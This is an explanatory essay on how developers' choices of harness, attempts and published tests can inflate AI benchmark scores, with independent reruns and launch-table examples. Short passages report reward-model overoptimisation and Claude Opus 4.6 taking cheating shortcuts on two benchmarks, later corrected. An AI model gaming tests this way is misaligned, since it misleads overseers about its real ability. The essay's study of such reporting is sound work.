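# How AI developers' incentives inflate reported benchmark and safety results

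## How a benchmark score is produced and what it means to inflate one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. AI developers run most of the tests whose results they publish. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house.

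Many readers first see a model's results in a launch post, the web page where the company announces the model and presents its headline scores, the ones it chooses to highlight. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives scores of 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Many of the test conditions are in footnotes. A system card is a longer document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards, often with capability scores as well. Anthropic publishes one with each release, and the card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Leaderboards rank models from many companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a results hub that combines its own test runs with figures from official leaderboards and primary sources.

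Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, describe benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models. They also expect benchmarks to help officials decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

### From a model to a published number

A developer that tests its own model controls nearly every step in producing the published score. Outsiders usually write the questions and the scoring rule, though the developer has some discretion there too. The GPT-6 Astra launch is a useful example because OpenAI disclosed many of its choices.

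The developer alone decides which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots (copies of the model saved at different times) and often a variant without safeguards. By default, the results in Anthropic's Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and warns that ordinary ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

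The benchmark's maker writes the questions, but the developer can choose an edition or a subset. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, comes from the part of the benchmark that works without internet access. The developer also writes the prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that no two used the same set-up. The default temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the model's answers, ranged from 0 to 1. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code and few new test files. OpenAI says that the message resembles one in its coding product and that it did not optimise the wording for the test.

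Tasks with many steps also need a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Epoch AI regards the scaffold as the biggest single influence on scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The scaffold, prompts, limits and scoring code together make up the harness. The developer normally assembles the harness and sets the computing budget, which includes how long the model may reason, how many turns it gets and how much memory the test machine has. Even the machine's memory can affect results. When Anthropic engineers set up the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

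The developer also chooses how many attempts to count. SRE-Bench tests the ability to work out what a compiled program does. Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Both figures are correct, but the second is a pass@4 score, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. It applies to a user who can recognise the right answer among four. Anthropic instead averaged five attempts per task for a chart in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

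Scoring is mechanical for multiple-choice questions. For code, a test suite runs the model's program, and for free-form answers, a second language model often grades the response. The benchmark's maker usually sets the scoring rule and the developer implements it, sometimes with a choice of options. The OSWorld figure, for instance, includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Last, the developer decides freely which results to publish. OpenAI notes under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so two rows for one model may come from different reasoning settings. In the same tables, Astra scores 39.0% on a new set of browser vulnerabilities and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's score was low because of a cap of 300 turns, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower figure but only a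 little over three times the higher one.

### Standard error

Even with every setting fixed, a score would come out differently on another set of questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the whole supply would give. For questions marked right or wrong, with score p on n questions, it is

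SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that gets 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 80% to 90%.

Suppose a rival scores 83%. The two-point lead amounts to four questions. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 3.7 points, so the confidence interval for the true lead runs from −5 to +9 points. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which is more precise because the luck they share in the choice of questions cancels out. If their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.6 points, but the interval still runs from −3 to +7. Without this pairing, a two-point lead would need about 2,600 questions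 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The simple formula can also understate the standard error. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss several at once. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives.

Developers seldom report any of this. Miller describes a habit of putting the highest number in bold without testing whether the lead is statistically significant, and names the technical report on the Llama 3 models as a recent exception. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond by 96.0% to 95.3%, a gap about half the standard error for a single run. Leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public ranking and found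 that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

This kind of noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, but it inflates the reported score when someone looks at several noisy results and publishes the best.

### What counts as inflation

Inflation is the amount by which a published figure exceeds what the released model would score on average, over many runs, under the conditions readers assume. Unlike fraud, which means inventing a result or knowingly misdescribing it, inflation does not require intent, and every number in an inflated table can come from a real run.

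Honest error is different because it does not consistently raise or lower scores. A crashed test machine lowers a score, and a mistake about training data can raise one. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training set of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. It then corrected this to say that the training data had mixed the public training and test puzzles. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. An uncorrected error can inflate a figure, but it gives little evidence of a motive unless a company's errors keep making its results look better.

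Inflation is harder to distinguish from elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability. A poor prompt or a broken tool can make a model score below its ability, so some tuning makes a score more accurate. According to Epoch AI, a shared, standard scaffold suits comparisons between models, while measuring the best that current AI can do calls for the leading products. Customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", adjusting the set-up until the score on that particular test goes up. A reasonable check is whether the improvement carries over to new tasks of the same kind. If it does, the tuning revealed ability that users can also use.

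Three cases show how the definition works. In the first, a developer publishes a score from a version it never releases. The definition measures inflation against the released model, so the score is inflated by the full difference between the two versions' scores. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench comes close to this. OpenAI obtained it without production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to write working exploits for vulnerabilities, so a customer could not expect 100%. OpenAI states both facts further down the post, but not beside the headline figure. Removing the safeguards was the right way to test how dangerous the underlying model is, but the resulting score is too high for a reader deciding what to buy.

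In the second case, a developer spends 100 times the usual amount on computing and discloses this next to the score. This is realistic, since Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on an ARC-AGI benchmark. Suppose the developer's model scores 88% at the high cost and 75% at the usual one. Readers who know the cost assume the right conditions, so inflation is zero. In the third case, the developer reports the same 88% without disclosing the cost. Readers will assume something like normal use, so inflation is 13 points.

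So the same score from the same run can be sound or inflated, depending on what the developer reports with it. This is also the definition's weakness, because readers make different assumptions and a chart can be shared online without its footnote. The fairest default is probably to assume the released product's ordinary settings, unless the developer states others where readers will see them with the score.

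### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind these worries is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when a metric, such as a benchmark score, stands in for a goal, such as ability.

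The regressional variant requires only noise. A score equals ability plus luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose the true scores of a developer's candidate versions have a standard deviation of 1 point, and test noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, a version's expected true advantage is its measured advantage times 1² / (1² + 2.5²), or 0.14. A version that scored 4 points above the group average is then probably only about 0.6 points better. The highest scorer is still the best choice, so this failure is mild. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that when the gap between metric and goal is occasionally enormous, a higher score can go with lower ability among the very top scores.

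Extremal failures occur when a metric that works in the middle of its range stops working at the end. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a score to an instrument reading whose error in measuring ability depends on where in the range the model falls. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 tasks in its new browser-vulnerability test may be impossible under the rules, so the highest legitimate score is unknown. A higher score probably means a better hacker up to that point, but a score above it could only come from a loophole or a fault in the scoring.

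In the causal variant, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, which makes their marks less informative about other things. A developer does much the same if it trains a model to spot implausible options in multiple-choice questions. This raises the model's GPQA score without teaching it any more science.

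The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, buyers might choose models by their rank on a leaderboard where the public votes for the better of two answers. The buyers want a useful model, but the developer wants sales, so it submits a version tuned to voters' liking for long, friendly replies. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Both points have force here, since a developer gaming a leaderboard can use luck, extremes or test drilling, and even a scrupulous developer that releases its best-scoring version will overstate that version's ability.

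AI researchers use the same vocabulary for a different problem, in which the model games its reward during training. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second system that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which good answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. This problem misleads the developer, whereas a developer that games its published measure misleads the reader.

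The two problems overlap when a model finds a shortcut during the test. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in the model's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model records a cut in the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A similar check lowered the model's best single-agent result on BrowseComp, a web-search test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The model's behaviour had inflated both scores by a trivial amount, and Anthropic corrected them. If Anthropic had known about the shortcuts and left the scores unchanged, the company would have been responsible for the inflation.

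## Why developers gain from high scores, and what independent reruns find

The usual reason for expecting inflated scores is that developers have an incentive to produce them. The argument runs as follows:

- Good scores bring a developer money, users and staff.
- The developer controls how it produces its scores and which ones it publishes.
- Readers cannot tell how much to subtract.
- Published scores therefore run too high.

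Because developers gain from high scores, we can expect reported scores to be inflated, but the incentive alone is not enough to estimate by how much. Inflation of either ten points or a tenth of a point would fit the argument, so the conclusion needs a separate check against reruns by outsiders. The argument applies mainly to capability scores, since a developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model could help cause serious harm.

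### What a high score is worth

Developers behave as if scores matter to customers. Eriksson and colleagues found that benchmarks are central to the marketing of new models, and OpenAI put three scores in the opening paragraph of its Astra post. Neither fact shows how many customers an extra point attracts. That would be hard to measure, because a better model usually scores higher and would also sell better if nobody published benchmark scores.

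Investors have reacted to news about model performance at least once. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, large US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. R1 performed well for a low cost, and investors feared that cheaper training would upset existing business models. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a higher score is worth when costs are equal.

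Scores may also be becoming less important commercially. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best models from the top four companies were within 22 rating points of each other in March 2026. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time. Stanford HAI suggests that cost, speed and reliability may matter more to users as models become harder to tell apart.

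Close scores can also make inflation more tempting, because a smaller increase is enough to change the ranking. In a set of published GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI collected, the top three models were within 1.8 points of each other, so two points of inflation would have moved the third model into first place.

The claim about staff is plausible, since researchers may prefer to join a company that appears to be ahead, but neither the marketing nor the stock market episode is evidence either way. There is good evidence that developers want high scores, but only weak evidence of how much they gain from them.

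### Whether readers can correct for inflation

Developers have extensive control over their results, but anyone can repeat a test if the questions are public and the model is for sale. However, Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and that non-standard prompting makes comparisons between them unreliable.

Inflated scores are harder to correct for when the amount of inflation varies between developers. If every developer added three points and readers knew this, they could subtract three points and nobody would be misled. A developer that reported honestly would then look three points worse than it was, so it would have a reason to inflate too. But if one company adds one point and another adds six, readers cannot tell from a table of scores which is which.

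Economists have a more optimistic theory about sellers who withhold information. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie, and buyers know he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more.

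The general proof follows the same steps. A seller can always disclose his product's exact quality and get the price buyers would pay for it, so he never accepts less. Suppose that sellers whose products differ in quality all make the same vague statement. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they will pay something between the price of the worst and the price of the best. The seller with the best product would earn more by disclosing its exact quality, so he does. The seller with the next best product then faces the same choice, and eventually only the worst is left. Buyers therefore assume that any vague statement describes the worst product that fits it, and sellers respond by telling the whole truth. Grossman shows that this result holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

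The same thing would happen with benchmark scores under the right conditions. Suppose that scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers know every developer has run it. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so readers lower their estimate to 25, and the developers between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only developers who scored zero are willing to stay silent.

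*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a case closer to a launch post. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one, but he cannot misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about the missing data, so the salesman discloses everything. If the buyer cannot tell, the salesman reports the favourable data and withholds the rest.

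### When readers do not know which tests a developer ran

Hundreds of benchmarks exist and no developer runs them all, so readers of a launch post often can't tell whether a missing score means a bad result or no result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined the similar question of why corporate managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. In later models in this tradition, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to disclose.

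*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the idea to a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller tells buyers when he learns that quality is high but keeps quiet when he learns that it is low. Buyers cannot distinguish a seller hiding low quality from one with an inconclusive test, so they value the bad product somewhat too highly.

The effect is easy to calculate for the evenly spread scores above. Suppose that a share q of developers run the test and readers cannot tell which ones did. A developer publishes if its score is higher than the average that readers expect from a silent developer. Writing s for √(1 − q), that threshold is

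t = 100 × s / (1 + s)

If three developers in four run the test, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 33. Half of all developers then publish no score. Half of these never ran the test and would have averaged 50, while the other half ran it and averaged about 17, so together they average 33. Readers therefore treat an unpublished score of 10 as if it were 33. The published scores average 67, although the average across all models is 50.

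If 99% of developers run the test, the threshold falls to 9, and if all of them do, it falls to zero, which is Grossman's result. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* instead varies the chance that investors find out whether a firm has information. The higher that chance, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. So a developer could hide less if readers had a reliable list of the tests it ran, even one without results.

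Careful readers in this example are right on average, since silent developers do average 33, but they overrate some models and underrate others. Readers would overrate silent developers as a group only if they were too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are too trusting, using a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their stated expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

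Suppose readers in the benchmark example make this mistake and always assume that a silent developer has an average model. Developers will then publish only scores above 50. If three in four developers run the test, the silent developers' models will average 35, so readers will overrate them by 15 points.

A laboratory game is only a rough guide to the AI market, where some buyers are experts and new models appear every few weeks. But the feedback condition still matters, because players who got feedback could learn from it, while readers of a launch post find out about a withheld score only if someone else runs the test and publishes the result.

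Withholding low scores makes the published set look better than the full set would, without necessarily inflating any single score. When test noise is large, it also inflates individual scores, because developers drop some results that were low by chance and keep some that were high by chance.

### Reputation, rivals and users

Reputation is one of three pressures that work against inflated scores. Klein and Leffler (1981) gave the standard account, which Rasmusen (1989) summarises in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*. A seller that expects to charge more than its costs in future will maintain quality now to protect those profits. By the same reasoning, a company that would gain 10 from an inflated score and lose 100 if caught should report honestly if the chance of being caught is above 10%.

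The chance that outsiders notice inflation depends on its size. They will notice if a developer reports 90% for a model and everyone else gets 70%, but they can hardly detect a gap of one or two points, which is within the noise of a single run. Concern for reputation should therefore do a lot to prevent large inflation on tests that outsiders can repeat, but very little to prevent small inflation.

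Rivals have the motive and skill to check each other's claims, and they often print competitors' scores next to their own. But a company looks better when its rival scores low, and it can lower that score, even unintentionally, by putting less effort into the rival's set-up. In OpenAI's launch table, a limit on the number of turns roughly halved the score of the company's own older model.

Few users would notice a benchmark score inflated by two points, which amounts to two extra mistakes in a hundred difficult questions. They also judge a model on their own work, not on the benchmark's questions. A product that disappoints users will lose customers, but even a larger disappointment may not be due to inflation. Stanford HAI points out that a valid score does not always carry over to real use.

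Together these pressures suggest that on a public test that is easy to repeat, inflation should be small where it exists at all.

### Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own tests. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the published scores came from papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

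For each model, Epoch divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own result. It treated gaps of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction as statistically significant (p < 0.05).

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
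| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (third-party figure) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

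None of the gaps is significant. Epoch concludes that developers' scores mostly match its own and that systematic overestimation appears to be rare. It also found no evidence that developers were asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, which can raise a score. The eight models rank in the same order in both columns.

This is good evidence against large inflation on this benchmark, but weaker evidence against small inflation, because the test could detect only large gaps. The published score would have had to exceed Epoch's by 3.9 points for Grok 4, and by 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, for the gap to count as significant. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test would detect a 3-point inflation only about one time in five.

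Pooling the models gives a more precise test. Excluding Mistral, whose figure was not the company's own, the mean gap is 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If the seven models' errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of about 1.0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to +3.1 points. This range includes both zero and inflation of two or three points. Six of the seven gaps are positive. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six would be positive one time in sixteen.

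The standard errors may be too large for comparing Epoch's scores with the developers'. They are close to what the simple formula gives for 198 questions. For a score of 73.2%, for example, the formula gives 3.1 points and Epoch reports 3.2. Most of this error therefore reflects luck in which questions the benchmark contains. Because Epoch and the developers used the same questions, this luck largely cancels out, as in Miller's paired comparisons. The remaining error comes from variation between runs, on both sides, and is probably smaller. If it were half as large as the table suggests, the mean gap of 1.1 points would be statistically significant. Settling this would require the developers' results for each question.

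Even a real gap of one point may exist because the developer did better elicitation than Epoch, which used a standard set-up, and not because the developer inflated its score. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal a consistent bias in its own method. If its set-up made every model score one point too low, honest developers would appear to have inflated their scores by one point.

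A rerun on the same questions can check whether the developer reported its result accurately, but not whether the model would do as well on new questions of the same kind. If GPQA's questions or answers got into a model's training data, its score would be equally inflated in the developer's run and Epoch's.

Stanford HAI reports that some models, including OpenAI's o3, have done worse in third-party tests than in their developers' own. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because a rerun that confirms a score is less likely to make the news. Epoch's table is a better guide, since it also includes models whose reruns confirmed the published scores.

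### A statistical test for gaming

A different approach is to look for models that do suspiciously well on the benchmarks developers like to report. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit these numbers to the known scores with the formula

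score = σ( α (C − D) )

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The full data set had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues sorted 41 benchmarks into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it, which was true of 26. If developers tune their models to the tests they report, or report the tests on which their models do well, the models should appear more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks than on the other 15.

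The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left 9 optimised-for benchmarks, which they compared with the 10 others that had results for the most models. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Because the capability scale has no natural zero, one benchmark had to appear in both groups to link them, and they repeated the analysis with different linking benchmarks.

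On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimised-for group of benchmarks. To test whether chance could explain this difference, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference each time. Depending on the linking benchmark, between 10% and 37% of random splits produced a difference at least as large as the real one. They found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

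A difference of 0.12 units would matter if it were real. It is nearly as large as the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which is 0.14 units by the same method, and it represents two to three months of progress at the paper's estimated pace. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it would raise a score near 50% by about 3 points. The difference is in the direction the incentive argument predicts, but the data are too noisy to distinguish it from zero, so the study leaves roughly the same possibilities open as Epoch's comparison.

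The study could also have missed gaming for several reasons:

- **The sorting rule is crude.** One published score from one developer puts a benchmark in the optimised-for group for every model, including models whose developers paid no attention to it. This dilutes any effect.
- **The formula can absorb a shared gain.** If tuning raised every model's score on a benchmark equally, the method would conclude that the benchmark was easier, and no model would look inflated.
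- **The data leave out some likely cases.** The researchers deliberately avoided models that had been heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as systems with special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified. This was sensible for measuring general capability, but it removed some of the systems in which gaming would be easiest to find.
- **Many of the scores are not the developers' own.** Epoch ran several of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond. The study can detect a model that developers have tuned to a test, but it is poorly suited to detecting a developer that reports a higher score than others can reproduce.

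Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employed two of its five authors. The researchers published their code, so others can repeat the analysis with a better sorting rule.

### Why a multiple-choice test leaves less room

Inflation should be small on GPQA Diamond because the questions are the same for everyone and a program can check the answers. The model needs no scaffold, so the developer's main choices are the prompt, the randomness setting, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. Outsiders can repeat the test cheaply, which makes a large exaggeration risky. By September 2026, high scores also left little room for inflation, since a model that truly scores 95% cannot gain more than 5 points. Epoch AI warns that its findings may not hold for other benchmarks.

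Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, give developers many more ways to raise a score than single-step tests do. Developers can change the scaffold, the turn limit or the test machine. If a developer keeps its harness private, an outsider who gets a lower score cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or had better software.

Leaderboards based on votes have no fixed questions or answers, so a rerun would mean collecting thousands of new votes. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena, one such leaderboard, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb Arena, a charge the company disputed. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's check on GPQA Diamond, but a rerun of that benchmark's 198 science questions could not have settled the dispute.

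## Choosing which tests to publish

Selective reporting means choosing which benchmarks to publish according to how well one's model does on them. Each published score may be correct, but the set as a whole makes the model look better than it is. An outsider can check the published scores by rerunning the tests, but this doesn't reveal anything about the scores the developer left out.

A developer can make its model look stronger by omitting weak results, or by comparing it only with weak rivals or with its own older models. It can also stop reporting a benchmark once a rival leads on it, or introduce a new one on which its own model comes first.

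OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) shows how placement alone can make a company's models look better. Near the top is a table of nine benchmarks, and an OpenAI model has the best score shown on each. The table omits SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 64.3% to 58.6%. Claude's score appears only in a longer table near the end of the page, while the main text gives OpenAI's own score and compares it with "previous models". OpenAI disclosed the result, but someone who read only the first table would think that its models led on every benchmark. Two of the nine rows also have no score for Claude. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* remarked that comparisons with competitors were sometimes missing.

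New benchmarks are harder to judge because developers often have good reasons to make them. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that a new model may be too capable for the old tests or have abilities they didn't cover. But a developer that releases a model and a test together can use the test to signal that it is ahead of its competitors, especially if it trained the model to do well on that test.

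### How much selection can add

Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and the measured difference between them on each test has a standard error of 2.8 points. This is about the standard error for two models that each score 80% on 400 questions. The 20 differences should average about zero.

Now one developer publishes only the eight tests with the best differences for its model. If the noise follows a bell curve, the largest of 20 differences is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, the next is 1.41 above and the eighth is 0.31 above. The best eight average 0.93 standard errors, so

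apparent lead = 0.93 × 2.8 ≈ 2.6 points

The 12 unpublished differences average −1.7 points. The developer's model will be ahead on all eight published tests about 87% of the time. The standard error of an average of eight differences is 2.8 / √8, or 1.0 point, so a lead of 2.6 points looks statistically significant to anyone who doesn't know about the other 12 tests. If the developer published its best 16 tests instead, the apparent lead would fall to 0.9 points.

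This lead is pure luck and would disappear on new questions. Real models also have different strengths, which makes selection more powerful and harder to detect. Suppose the true differences still average zero across the tests but have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best eight measured differences then average 4.5 points, of which about 3 are real. Outsiders who repeated those eight tests would confirm most of the lead, although the two models are equally good on average across all 20.

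### What developers highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which tests developers choose. It records every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, four Chinese companies and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The announcements for 112 of the models highlighted at least one benchmark.

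The releases analysed used 231 benchmarks in all. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, and the 15th most common in only 16.0%. Buyers comparing two models from their launch posts will therefore find few tests in common.

These percentages count each benchmark once, whether many developers report it, as they do GPQA Diamond, or one company used it a single time. A score picked at random from a launch post is therefore more likely to have a counterpart elsewhere than the 63.2% suggests. Some of the variety also has ordinary causes. The data include models that produce images, audio or video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and had little time to spread.

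Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Relabelling a test doesn't change the score, but it lets a developer claim strength in whichever skill it wants to advertise.

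Baack and colleagues also found that, across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. The shift was strongest among the benchmarks that Western developers used, where industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those published in 2025. Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own.

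Just over half of those 36 benchmarks dated from 2025, which Baack and colleagues take as a sign that the practice is growing. But a sample from one year is weak evidence of a trend, because developers may have made just as many tests in earlier years and since stopped using them.

The study has other limits. It covers launch announcements but not system cards, where developers may report further results. One author assigned the skill categories, although the others reviewed them. Most importantly, the researchers could not see unpublished results. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a daily test of language models, cites the study to support the claim that developers often publish their evaluations selectively. The claim may be true, but the study's data cannot establish it, because the 63.2% would be the same if every developer had run a different set of tests and published all the results.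 The figures show that reporting is fragmented, which makes it easier to conceal a bad score, but they are not evidence that anyone did.

### GPT-6 Astra's launch table

In its September 2026 post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as state-of-the-art on "professional work". The post's tables have 40 rows, but none is for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. *GDPval* (2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average.

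OpenAI had promoted GDPval in earlier releases. When it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI put the result in its opening table. By July, OpenAI had switched in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) to GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates models on a chess-style scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead on that version, with 1,760 points to 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's September table did not include GDPval-AA.

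Six days after the Astra launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) published its own result, in which Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, Sol. On a chess-style scale, that gap means Sol's work would be better about 56% of the time. So OpenAI's table lacks a test that the company created and had featured in earlier launches, and on which its new model did worse than the old one.

This fits the pattern of dropping a benchmark after losing the lead, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped it for that reason. OpenAI didn't explain the omission in the post and may not have run the test at all. The low score is also a poor guide to Astra's professional work in general. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, and scored about 90 points higher than Sol on a test of longer office projects.

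OpenAI also published several unfavourable results and left out a favourable one. A Claude model beats Astra in five rows of the tables. One is Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scores 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. OpenAI added this test, which was not in the July tables. It left out GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, although Artificial Analysis ranked Astra first on it.

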